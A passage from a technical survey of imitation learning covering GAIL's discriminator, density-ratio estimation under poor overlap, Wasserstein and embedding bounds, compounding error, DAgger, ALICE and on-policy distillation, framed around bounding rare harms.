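(Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner.)

The conversion in step 3 follows from what the discriminator maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\log(1-D)]$$

Each pair contributes $d_E\log D+d_\pi\log(1-D)$. A discriminator of unlimited flexibility can choose $D$ separately for every pair, so the best value is where the derivative is zero, $d_E/D=d_\pi/(1-D)$. This gives

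$$D^*=\frac{d_E}{d_E+d_\pi},\qquad \frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\frac{d_E}{d_\pi}$$

if the two samples are the same size, which is the earlier propensity-score identity with the labels swapped.

Substituting $D^*$ into the objective gives $2\,\mathrm{JS}-2\log 2$, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so GAIL's policy update reduces this divergence if the discriminator is optimal. Any other discriminator scores lower, so its average score on fresh data gives only a lower bound on the divergence. As with Ke and colleagues' algorithm, a lower bound cannot support a safety guarantee.

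### When the classifier separates everything

If the learner and the demonstrator never visit the same pairs, the best discriminator outputs 1 on all the demonstrator's pairs and 0 on all the learner's. The objective then reaches its maximum of zero, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals $\log 2$. The divergence is therefore the same for a learner that drives one centimetre outside the demonstrator's range as for one that drives into a river.

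Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved this for the image generators on which Ho and Ermon modelled GAIL. If the supports of the real and generated images are disjoint and bounded, some smooth discriminator separates them perfectly and is flat on both. The same holds if the supports are thin surfaces in a high-dimensional space, because two such surfaces typically intersect only in a negligible set. They also trained a generator, froze it, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in under 50 updates, even when the generator's images looked very good.

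An image generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient, so it gets no learning signal from a flat discriminator. GAIL's learner receives only reward values, but the effect is similar. If all its state-action pairs earn the same reward, reinforcement learning cannot favor a near miss over a crash.

With finite data, a classifier can perfectly separate samples from two distributions even when the distributions are identical. In a continuous space, two independent draws coincide with probability zero. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, conclude that the two datasets are disjoint with probability 1, so a flexible enough classifier can memorise which dataset each point came from. A network with one hidden layer is flexible enough if its parameter count grows in proportion to the number of points times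 their dimension. In the paper's test with two Gaussians, a larger sample did not prevent the overfitting.

Imitation datasets are small enough for this to matter. Chirra and colleagues use ten demonstrations per task and keep every twentieth step, which leaves about 500 pairs for a robot task with 1,000-step episodes. With two hidden layers of 100 units, Ho and Ermon's discriminator has more than 10,000 weights.

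In the running example, the data barely constrain the ratio on $B$. Suppose the engineer runs the learner for 1,000 episodes to match the 1,000 in the demonstrator's log. About ten of the learner's episodes enter $B$, and most likely none of the demonstrator's do. The true value of $d_\pi/d_E$ on $B$ is 100, and a discriminator that outputs this ratio has a total loss of 0.1 on those ten episodes. A discriminator that outputs a ratio of a million has a loss of 0.00001. The wrong ratio therefore fits slightly better, and the engineer cannot detect the error from this sample.

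In practice, engineers use methods that stop the discriminator from becoming perfect. GAIL updates it with only one gradient step per round, using new samples from the learner each time. Many implementations also penalise steep gradients. Thanh-Tung and colleagues penalise any nonzero gradient along the lines between real and generated points, which pushes the classifier towards the true optimum as the distributions converge. These measures work well enough for GAIL to match its demonstrator exactly on a simulated humanoid, where behavioural cloning never passed 60%. But they rely on the assumption that the ratio varies smoothly, and the choice of method matters a great deal. In Chirra and colleagues' tests on three small video games, on a scale where the demonstrator scores 1, GAIL averaged 0.85 with no regularisation of the discriminator and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, a common technique.

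### How the reward treats a saturated ratio

The log ratio is $\ell=\log(d_E/d_\pi)$. The table shows the reward under five methods for a pair the learner visits as often as the demonstrator does, a pair it visits 100 times as often, and a pair the demonstrator never visits.

| Method | Reward | Equal frequency | Learner 100 times as often | Demonstrator never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | $\ell$ | 0 | −4.6 | $-\infty$ |
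| GAIL | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0 |
| GAIL-heuristic | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −0.69 | −4.6 | $-\infty$ |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| DAIL | $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(\ell)\,(1+\tanh\ell)$ | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0 |

AIRL and GAIL-heuristic can penalize a visit to $B$ without limit, but the size of the penalty depends on the discriminator's output where the data constrain it least. On a pair that only the learner visits, changing the output from $\ell=-10$ to $\ell=-20$ doubles AIRL's penalty but changes the discriminator's loss by less than 0.00005. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the success of one earlier implementation of the KL methods to clipping the discriminator's output, which also caps the reward.

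GAIL and DAIL do not have this problem because their rewards flatten out near zero. A learner that spends one step in $B$ loses at most the reward for an ordinary step, or 0.1% of the total in a 1,000-step episode, unless the visit ends the episode or leads to further bad states. FAIRL does not discourage such visits. Its reward is highest at $\ell=-1$, where the learner visits a pair about 2.7 times as often as the demonstrator, and is never negative for pairs the learner over-visits.

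A negative reward can also encourage the learner to end episodes early. Suppose a crash ends an episode with 100 steps left. Under GAIL-heuristic, 100 steps of perfect imitation give a total reward of −69, whereas a crash that the learner makes 100 times as often as the expert gives −4.6, so the learner does better by crashing. AIRL's reward averages $-\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$ over the learner's own visits, so its average is negative until the match is perfect. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this incentive is why AIRL and GAIL-heuristic did poorly on the video games, where episodes can end early. Fixing the length of every episode removes the incentive. They did this for the robot tasks, but in the games it significantly reduced performance.

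To find their own method, DAIL, they had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose reward functions by recombining the four older ones. They trained a policy with each of 200 candidates and kept the candidates whose policies behaved most like the demonstrator. On the game used for the search, DAIL reduced the distance to the demonstrator's behaviour by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the score by 12.5%. It also did better on average across games and robot tasks not used in the search, although GAIL did better under two of five ways of regularising the discriminator.

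They attribute the improvement to the flat part of the curve. Most log ratios during training lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with near-random behaviour. GAIL still rewards such behaviour, but DAIL gives almost no reward below −1.8. This makes training more stable, but DAIL therefore treats a harmless oddity and a catastrophe alike once the learner visits each about six times as often as the demonstrator. The discovered function does not correspond to any f-divergence, so the bounds in the previous section do not apply to its objective.

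### The density chasm

Classifiers also fail when the two distributions have the same support but put most of their probability in regions that are far apart. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the *density-chasm problem* and finds that classifiers typically estimate ratios well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and often very badly above that.

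To isolate the cause, they took two Gaussians centred at zero, one a million times narrower than the other, and fitted a classifier that had the correct form and only one unknown parameter. With 10,000 samples from each, the estimate was still far off, and exponentially increasing the sample size reduced the error only linearly. This points to the finite sample as the cause, since neither a poor model nor poor optimisation could explain the error.

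For two Gaussians with the same unit variance in every direction, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Twenty nats therefore corresponds to a separation of $\sqrt{40}$, or about 6.3 standard deviations. In one dimension, the two distributions barely overlap, and the best possible classifier errs about once in 1,300 cases. In 50 dimensions, the same 20 nats requires a shift of only 0.9 standard deviations per coordinate, so a robot described by 50 sensor readings could cross the threshold without any single reading looking unusual. Small differences also add up over time for a classifier that compares whole episodes, since 0.2 nats per step becomes 20 over 100 steps. GAIL's discriminator avoids this accumulation because it classifies one state-action pair at a time.

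Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain the mechanism with an even simpler case. Let the two distributions be Gaussians with unit variance and means $m$ and $-m$. The true ratio is $e^{2mx}$, so a logistic regression should learn a weight of $2m$. But if every sample from the first is positive and every sample from the second is negative, a larger weight always fits better, and the estimate grows without bound. The estimate is finite only if some samples fall on the wrong side of zero, and the sample size needed to make this likely grows exponentially in $m^2$. With 1,000 samples from each distribution, zero separates them perfectly about 21% of the time when the KL divergence is 20 nats ($m=3.16$) and 94% of the time when it is 32 nats ($m=4$).

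Staying below the rule of thumb of twenty nats does not guarantee a good estimate. In the test with the narrow Gaussian, the KL divergence from the narrow distribution to the wide one is only about 13 nats. Choi and colleagues also show visibly inaccurate estimates for two Gaussians in the plane that are 9 nats apart.

Having samples from both distributions still helps a great deal. *Overlap, Not Moments* (2026) studies the simpler task of estimating a single constant that relates two densities. For unit-variance Gaussians a distance $r$ apart, the relative variance grows like $e^{r^2}$ with importance weights and like $r\,e^{r^2/8}$ with the best method that combines samples from both. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, these are about $2\times10^{17}$ and 940. This is a strong reason to run the learner, in a simulator if necessary, instead of judging it from the demonstrator's log alone.

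### Building a bridge between the samples

Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating density ratios when the two distributions barely overlap. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of any such method in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey covering fields from chemistry to climate science. A better method can help where overlap is thin, but where support is missing, a method has to restrict the question, report bounds or estimate something else.

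**Added noise.** Arjovsky and Bottou suggested adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs. According to the summary in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), this makes two supports that lie close together almost overlap, and the discriminator's gradients become useful again. But the classifier then estimates the ratio of the noisy distributions, which depends on how much noise the engineer adds. Suppose the demonstrator always drives in the centre of the lane and the learner always drives one metre to the side. At the learner's position, the true $d_\pi/d_E$ is infinite. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 metres it is 7.4, and with 0.2 metres it is about 270,000.

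**Telescoping.** Rhodes and colleagues create intermediate datasets by gradually mixing samples from one distribution with samples from the other. They train a classifier on each neighbouring pair and multiply the resulting ratios:

$$\frac{p_0}{p_m}=\frac{p_0}{p_1}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}}{p_m}$$

KL divergence grows with the square of the distance between Gaussians, so dividing a gap of 20 nats into four equal steps leaves only 1.25 nats per step. On the narrow-Gaussian problem, the method recovered the right parameter almost exactly from the same 10,000 samples.

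The product equals the true ratio only if every classifier is accurate at the point in question, but each one trains on data from its own part of the bridge. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, tested this on two well-separated Gaussians with three intermediate distributions. All four classifiers were accurate on their own training data, but they and their product were inaccurate on samples from the two original distributions. Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, add that small errors accumulate along the chain. They report that telescoping could model handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their own classifier predicts how much noise an image contains, and a second loss trains its gradient to remove that noise. Their method was the first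 ratio-based one to generate convincing photographs.

**Multinomial classifiers.** Srivastava and colleagues instead train a single classifier to distinguish the two original distributions and the intermediate ones. The difference between two of its outputs gives the log ratio wherever any of the distributions has data, so the classifier no longer has to work outside its training range. The method assumes that one can construct intermediate distributions that overlap with both originals. It did well in their tests, but Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025) note in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* that it has limitations in high dimensions.

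**Probability paths.** Yu and colleagues use infinitely many intermediate distributions $p_t$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and learn how fast the log density changes along the way:

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\int_0^1\partial_t\log p_t(x)\,dt$$

Conditioning on a data point gives the network an exact target to fit, which avoids a computationally intensive step in earlier versions of the method. The test distributions were Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every coordinate, a gap of 8 nats per dimension. The best variant was more accurate than the earlier method as the dimension rose, and each training step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15.

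They also prove an error bound, but it assumes that the rate of change varies smoothly with $t$, which excludes missing support. If $p_0(x)=0$ at some point that $p_1$ reaches, the integral is infinite, and a smoothly varying rate cannot produce an infinite integral. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) addresses this case by adding noise along the path, and proves that the noisy path covers at least as much of the space as the original. This widens the region where the classifier has data, but the intermediate data are artificial. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) acknowledges that its path method may struggle when supports do not overlap, and suggests plotting histograms of the estimated log ratio for the two samples. If the histograms do not overlap, the supports probably share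 little.

**Learned features.** Choi and colleagues first use an invertible network to map both samples into one compact region, then train the classifier there. Because the network is invertible, the density ratio at every point is unchanged, and the estimates improved in their experiments. Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map cannot bring two distributions closer, and found that the method did not work well on their problems. The objection is correct for f-divergences, which an invertible map leaves unchanged, so any improvement must come from making the ratio easier for the classifier to fit. A non-invertible map can make the distributions overlap, but it does so by discarding information. For example, if the features leave out the distance to the nearest pedestrian, a careful driver and a reckless one may look the same.

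All of these methods add intermediate samples but no demonstrator episodes, which limits what they can show about rare harms. A log of 1,000 episodes with no visits to $B$ is consistent with a demonstrator rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Intermediate data inside $B$ can show that the demonstrator's rate is lower than some auxiliary distribution's, but not how much lower. The methods succeed on Gaussians because a Gaussian's tail follows from its centre, so plentiful data near the centre are enough to determine the ratio in the tail. A driver's behaviour on an empty road has no comparable connection to that driver's chance of a collision.

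### Replacing the ratio with a distance

Other methods give up the ratio and measure how far apart the two sets of behaviour are. The best-known measure is the Wasserstein distance, which *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes as the replacement for Jensen–Shannon in a variant of GAIL called InfoGAIL:

$$W(d_\pi,d_E)=\sup_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[f]$$

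Here $f$ ranges over functions whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. The result is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It is informative even when the distributions do not overlap, because a learner one metre from the demonstrator's path scores better than one ten metres away.

A small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit $d_\pi(B)$. A demonstrator that drives one centimetre from a cliff edge and a learner that drives one centimetre over it are only two centimetres apart. But a limit follows if the demonstrator keeps a margin. Suppose it always stays at least a distance $r$ from $B$, and let $f$ be $r$ minus the distance to $B$, or zero where that is negative. This function equals $r$ inside $B$ and zero everywhere the demonstrator goes, so $W\ge r\,d_\pi(B)$ and

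$$d_\pi(B)\le\frac{W}{r}$$

With a margin $r$ of one metre and a Wasserstein distance $W$ of one centimetre, the learner spends at most 1% of its time in $B$. If the demonstrator spends a fraction $p$ of its time inside the margin, the bound becomes $W/r+p$, and 1,000 episodes without an entry into the margin can only establish that $p$ is below about 0.003. A demonstrator that stays further from danger tightens this bound, although it makes density ratios harder to estimate.

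The bound depends heavily on the choice of distance. Choosing one means deciding how many metres of lane position are equivalent to one metre per second of speed, and whether two camera images that differ by only a few pixels are close if those pixels show a child. $W$ is also difficult to estimate in high dimensions, because the error of the usual sample estimate shrinks very slowly as the number of samples grows.

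Methods based on an *embedding* compare average features instead. Ho and Ermon describe an older algorithm that minimises the distance between the average feature vectors of the learner and the demonstrator. If harm is a weighted sum of those features, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the difference in expected harm cannot exceed that distance. If harm depends on anything else, the distance can be zero while the learner causes harm the demonstrator never would. In their experiments, this algorithm did worse than random actions on a simulated four-legged robot. Kernel mean matching, which Choi and colleagues describe, uses richer features and produces ratios by reweighting one sample until its average embedding matches the other's. Without overlap, it can only put more weight on the demonstrator's pairs nearest the learner's, which assumes that nearby pairs are equally safe.

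## Errors that carry the learner outside the demonstrations

A learner's own errors cause part of its limited overlap with the demonstrations. Its actions determine which states it sees next, so one small error can put it in a state the demonstrator rarely visited. The learner has little data about such states and is more likely to err again, which takes it further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this *compounding error*, a form of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training data.

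*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car learning when to brake. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so the learner can predict the driver well by repeating the previous action. Suppose the driver changes pedals once every 100 steps. A policy that only repeats the previous action then has a 1% error rate on the demonstrations, but when it controls the car, it never moves again after braking.

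### Why the cost can grow with the square of time

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound for behavioural cloning, which two of them had proved earlier. An episode has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total cost. If the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at a rate $\epsilon$ in the states the *demonstrator* visits, then

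$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the learner can err, which makes the probability of ever leaving the demonstrator's path at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the steps after it leaves, where the bound assumes the maximum cost because $\epsilon$ contains no information about states off the path. With $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, the learner leaves the path in up to 10% of episodes and each departure adds up to 100 in cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 10.

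Some problems come close to this. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The learner averages 0.1 mistakes per 100 items when it always receives the correct previous item, but their formula gives 4.7 when it receives its own previous output instead.

Spencer and colleagues reprint this theorem with $\epsilon$ measured in the learner's states, apparently by mistake. The reprinted inequality is true, but it no longer describes behavioural cloning, which never measures its error in those states. An engineer who did know the error rate there could usually use a better bound.

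### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's states

That better bound is the basis of *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. DAgger first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs the policy, asks the demonstrator what it would have done in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains. After several rounds, the dataset covers the states the learner tends to reach.

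To see what this achieves, imagine that the learner controls the first part of an episode and the demonstrator the rest. Handing over one step later changes the expected cost by the effect of a single learner action. Adding up these changes over the episode gives the whole difference between the two policies:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\bigl[\text{extra cost of the learner's action at } s\bigr]\le uT\epsilon$$

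Here $d_\pi^t$ is the learner's distribution over states at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is now the learner's error rate on the states it visits. The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, and as large as $T$ when the damage is permanent.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were all much alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations included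 no states right next to an obstacle, and more of them would not have filled this gap in support.

DAgger's guarantee applies only to the best policy from a number of rounds that grows with $uT$. Its $\epsilon$ is the error of the best available policy on all the states collected during those rounds. A learner that cannot represent good behaviour in those states will have a large $\epsilon$ however many queries it makes.

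### Three regimes of overlap

Spencer and colleagues ask when an engineer can do without the queries, and distinguish three regimes.

In the *easy* regime, the demonstrator is *realisable*, meaning that some policy available to the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrator. With enough data, $\epsilon$ then goes to zero, leaving no error to compound.

In the *Goldilocks* regime the demonstrator is not realisable, perhaps because the learner's model is too small or its sensors are worse, so some error is unavoidable. But the demonstrator visits every state the learner will visit often enough that $d_\pi/d_E\le C$. This is the same kind of ratio cap that limited harm to $C\,d_E(B)$ earlier, applied here to states at each step. It lets an engineer convert an error rate in the demonstrator's states into a bound for the learner's:

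$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\text{extra cost}]=\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi}{d_E}\cdot\text{extra cost}\right]\le Cu\epsilon$$

Over $T$ steps this adds up to $TCu\epsilon$. The older bound still holds as well, so behavioural cloning satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+\min(TCu\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon)$$

In the *hard* regime, the demonstrator is not realisable, and the ratio is infinite because the learner reaches states the demonstrator never does. Only the $T^2\epsilon$ bound still holds, and Spencer and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, the learner then has to interact with the demonstrator.

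The table gives the bound on extra cost for $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$. The first column of results is for $\epsilon$ measured in the learner's own states, as in DAgger; the others are for $\epsilon$ measured in the demonstrator's states.

| Most that one error can cost ($u$) | Learner's states | Demonstrator's states, $C=5$ | $C=100$ | No limit on $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
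| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For $u=1$, capping the ratio at 5 reduces the bound from 10 to 0.5. The learner in the running example enters $B$ a hundred times as often as its demonstrator, so its $C$ is 100 and the cap gives no improvement. The bottom row matters most for safety. If a single error can be fatal, $u$ equals $T$, and neither good overlap nor DAgger improves the worst-case bound. Lowering $\epsilon$ still helps, especially in states where a fatal error is possible.

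It is also hard to tell which regime a problem is in. $C$ depends on the learner's final policy as well as on the demonstrations, so nobody can compute it before training. A finite log is also not enough to prove that $C$ is finite. Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is fairly common in real applications, but they don't measure how common it is.

### Reweighting the demonstrations with a simulator

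They propose *ALICE* (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) for the Goldilocks regime, a family of methods that use a fixed set of demonstrations and a simulator. The simplest version trains the learner on the demonstrator's state-action pairs, weighting the loss at each state by an estimate of $d_\pi(s)/d_E(s)$. Errors in states the learner visits often then count for more, so a learner that cannot avoid all errors can shift them to states it rarely visits.

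The weights depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the weights. ALICE handles this by running the current policy in the simulator, estimating the ratio from the states it reaches, retraining with the new weights and repeating. (A version that is easier to analyse trains a separate policy for each time step, in order.) The resulting guarantee is

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+Tu(\epsilon+\gamma)$$

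where $\epsilon$ is now the reweighted error and $\gamma$ is the average error in the estimated ratio. $C$ no longer appears, but $\gamma$ may easily take its place. In the example above with $u=1$, an average error of 0.1 in the ratio contributes 10 to the bound, as much as having no correction. In practice, Spencer and colleagues often raise the estimated ratio to a power between 0 and 1 to restrain unreasonably large values, which makes training more stable but undoes part of the correction.

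ALICE therefore still needs an accurate simulator, an accurate ratio and demonstrations that cover every state the learner visits. Reweighting can't help in a state with no demonstrations, because there are no samples to reweight. Another loss in the family avoids the ratio by matching the distribution of *next* states, but it requires that the learner can return to the demonstrator's distribution in a single step from any state it reaches. Its authors call this requirement very strong.

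Standard benchmarks could not show whether any of this helps, because plain behavioural cloning already came close to the demonstrator's score or beat it. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,258 on a simulated hopping robot, where the demonstrator scored 3,554, and 4,605 on a running one, where the demonstrator scored 4,487. Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including Ho and Ermon, had reported weak results for cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different models. Some of the apparent compounding of errors in the literature may therefore just be due to poor training.

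### When behavioural cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain part of this success. They prove that cloning with the usual logarithmic loss need not suffer from longer episodes if the demonstrator is realisable. For a deterministic demonstrator and $n$ demonstrated episodes, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

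where $R$ is the largest possible total cost of an episode and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. $T$ does not appear.

The proof considers whole episodes. Until the learner and the demonstrator first disagree, they are in the same states, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. The proof therefore doesn't need the step from the demonstrator's states to the learner's, which added the extra factor of $T$ in the older argument. Minimising the logarithmic loss also amounts to fitting the distribution of whole episodes, and the error of that fit shrinks as $n$ grows, however long the episodes are.

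The bound can still depend on $T$ in other ways. If losses accrue at every step, $R$ itself equals $T$. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step instead of one network throughout, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. The error also falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$, if the demonstrator acts randomly. Querying the demonstrator can help a learner with separate policies, because the largest loss one error can cause, $u$, then roughly replaces $R$ in the bound. Querying gives no general advantage to a learner with one network throughout, since the matching lower bounds that Foster and colleagues prove also apply to interactive algorithms. In their experiments, longer episodes did not hurt cloning on a walking robot or an Atari game, but they did on a bracket-closing task, where the demonstrator's own policy became more complex with length.

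The guarantee is still weak for rare harms. If the cost is 1 for any episode that enters $B$ and 0 otherwise, then $R=1$. With 1,000 episodes, 95% confidence and only a million candidate policies, the learner's harm rate could exceed the demonstrator's by as much as 0.14. Lowering this bound to 0.0001, the demonstrator's own harm rate in the running example, would take about 1.4 million episodes.

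Language models show a similar pattern. Developers clone a teacher by *supervised fine-tuning* on its outputs, or use *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher scores them. The state in a language model is the text so far, so on-policy distillation is close to DAgger with a machine as the demonstrator. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) created realisable teachers by improving a model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original model to imitate them. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster.

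### When the learner cannot copy the demonstrator

Theorists often express overlap as a *coverage* or *concentrability coefficient*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines one as the largest ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy measure to that of the policy that collected the data. If this ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the data-collecting policy. Imitation looks easy by this standard because the demonstrator is both the target and the source of the data, so the ratio is exactly 1. But a learner that cannot copy the demonstrator has to aim at some other policy, which the demonstrations may not cover.

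Foster and colleagues find that in this case the dependence on $T$ returns under the ordinary measure of error. It disappears only if some available policy is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence over whole episodes, with the *learner's* probability in the denominator. (The chi-squared bound on harm had the demonstrator's there.) This condition is demanding because the divergence is infinite if the demonstrator does anything the learner cannot.

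Zhang and colleagues show that the problem arises even with a single decision, where errors cannot compound. The demonstrator may assign very little probability to the good responses the student can learn. For example, a strong teacher may solve problems in a way that is too advanced for a small student, and almost never write out the simpler solution the student could manage. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on answers from a teacher that solves over 95% of a set of school mathematics problems, the model performed much worse than the teacher. They prove that online learning can do better if the teacher's scores agree with the true reward, or disagree only in ways the student cannot exploit.

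In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study a learner that can represent the value of each action but not which action the demonstrator would choose. Suppose two actions have equal value for the demonstrator, who always picks the first. The learner cannot tell them apart and sometimes picks the second, which leads to a state with no demonstrations, where it has not learned how to act. In their three-state example, learners that choose actions from such values lose at least 0.25 points of reward on average, even with unlimited demonstrations. More generally, any offline method may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states.

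Interaction removes this barrier, and so does coverage. Viano and colleagues prove that an offline method succeeds if the demonstrator is optimal and its distribution covers the learner's, though they do not consider this easy to satisfy in practice. The result supports Spencer and colleagues' view that good overlap can replace queries, but it does not show how often such overlap exists.

### Demonstrators that make mistakes

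So far the learner has tried to match the demonstrator as it is. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that the demonstrator follows a good policy but at each step, with probability $\eta$, draws its action from a noise distribution instead. The learner aims to do as well as the good policy without the noise.

This is also an overlap problem, but over whole episodes. An episode of $T$ steps contains no noise with probability $(1-\eta)^T$, so an episode can be up to $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ times as likely under the clean policy as in the data. With 10% noise and 100 steps, about one episode in 38,000 has no noise. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed for offline learning grows like $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$ in the worst case, even if the learner knows the noise distribution. At 10% noise, this factor is about 46,000 for 100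 steps and 1.75 billion for 200.

If the learner acts and the noisy demonstrator only comments, a mistaken comment does not change where the episode goes next. The learner can reach late states without noise and average over many comments. The number of rounds needed then grows at most as $T^2$, and does not grow with $T$ if the clean policy is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions.

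On-policy distillation does not always solve the problem, and its success depends heavily on how the student generates its episodes. In a test on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 with 20% noise, supervised fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation both learned nothing after more than a million interactions. A variant called NAIL, in which the student always takes its most probable action while generating, reached perfect accuracy. On school mathematics problems with a teacher so noisy that it scored 0%, only one of two NAIL variants made any progress.

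Sriraman and colleagues motivate their model by saying that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning even when student and teacher share an architecture. Zhang and colleagues tested that situation and found no advantage for on-policy distillation. The modular addition results fit Zhang and colleagues' account, since fine-tuning learned fastest when the teacher made no mistakes. On the mathematics problems, all the online methods beat fine-tuning with a clean teacher, but that student was about a quarter of the teacher's size and probably could not copy it.

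### Where recovery data can come from

A learner that can copy its demonstrator almost perfectly seldom needs to recover from its own mistakes. A less accurate learner needs information about states outside the demonstrations, which someone has to provide by demonstrating recoveries, simulating them or answering queries about them.

Demonstrations are enough if they already include the states the learner will reach. Skilled demonstrators rarely enter all of these states by accident, so engineers may have to stage them, as Theocharous and colleagues did with simulated near-collisions. Staging covers only the situations that engineers anticipate, and the learner may reach others.

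A simulator shows where the learner's own mistakes lead, but not what the demonstrator would have done there. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that a learner that must make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to discover which ones are costly. Their method uses a reward learned from the demonstrations and starts practice episodes in chosen states, so the learner need not find its own way there. They prove that these starting states should cover the states that the best policy the learner can carry out would visit. For example, a learner that cannot balance on a tightrope gains little from practising halfway along it. But a learned reward, like GAIL's classifier, is least reliable in states with no demonstrations, so an explicit measure of harm, such as a collision check, is safer for dangerous states.

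Querying the demonstrator supplies the missing action, but in DAgger's basic form the learner must first reach the state. In Super Tux Kart a fall does no harm because the game puts the kart back on the track. The running example's learner enters $B$ once in 100 episodes, so collecting 100 labelled visits in the real world would take about 10,000 episodes and cause 100 harmful incidents. Early versions of a policy would probably cause more. DAgger allows the demonstrator to take control part of the time, which reduces incidents but also yields fewer useful queries.

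Running the learner in a simulator and asking a person about the results avoids the physical harm, but the person must then say what they would do at each instant without feeling the vehicle respond. Spencer and colleagues describe this as cognitively challenging and impractical in many settings. Queries are much easier when the demonstrator is another model, as in distillation, and a bad sentence generated by the learner does no harm unless someone acts on it.

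The demonstrator's advice can't help once a crash is unavoidable, so the most useful queries are about the moments just before, when a good driver could still recover. A demonstrator who always keeps well clear of danger may have little experience of those moments, so their answers could be wrong too.

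## Offline imitation with corrected state distributions

*Offline imitation learning* trains a policy from logged data alone. It is needed when an engineer cannot query the demonstrator, has no accurate simulator and cannot safely run an unfinished policy, as when a hospital wants to learn a treatment policy from past records. Behavioural cloning works offline but ignores the states the learner will reach. GAIL accounts for those states, but it has to run the learner to do so.

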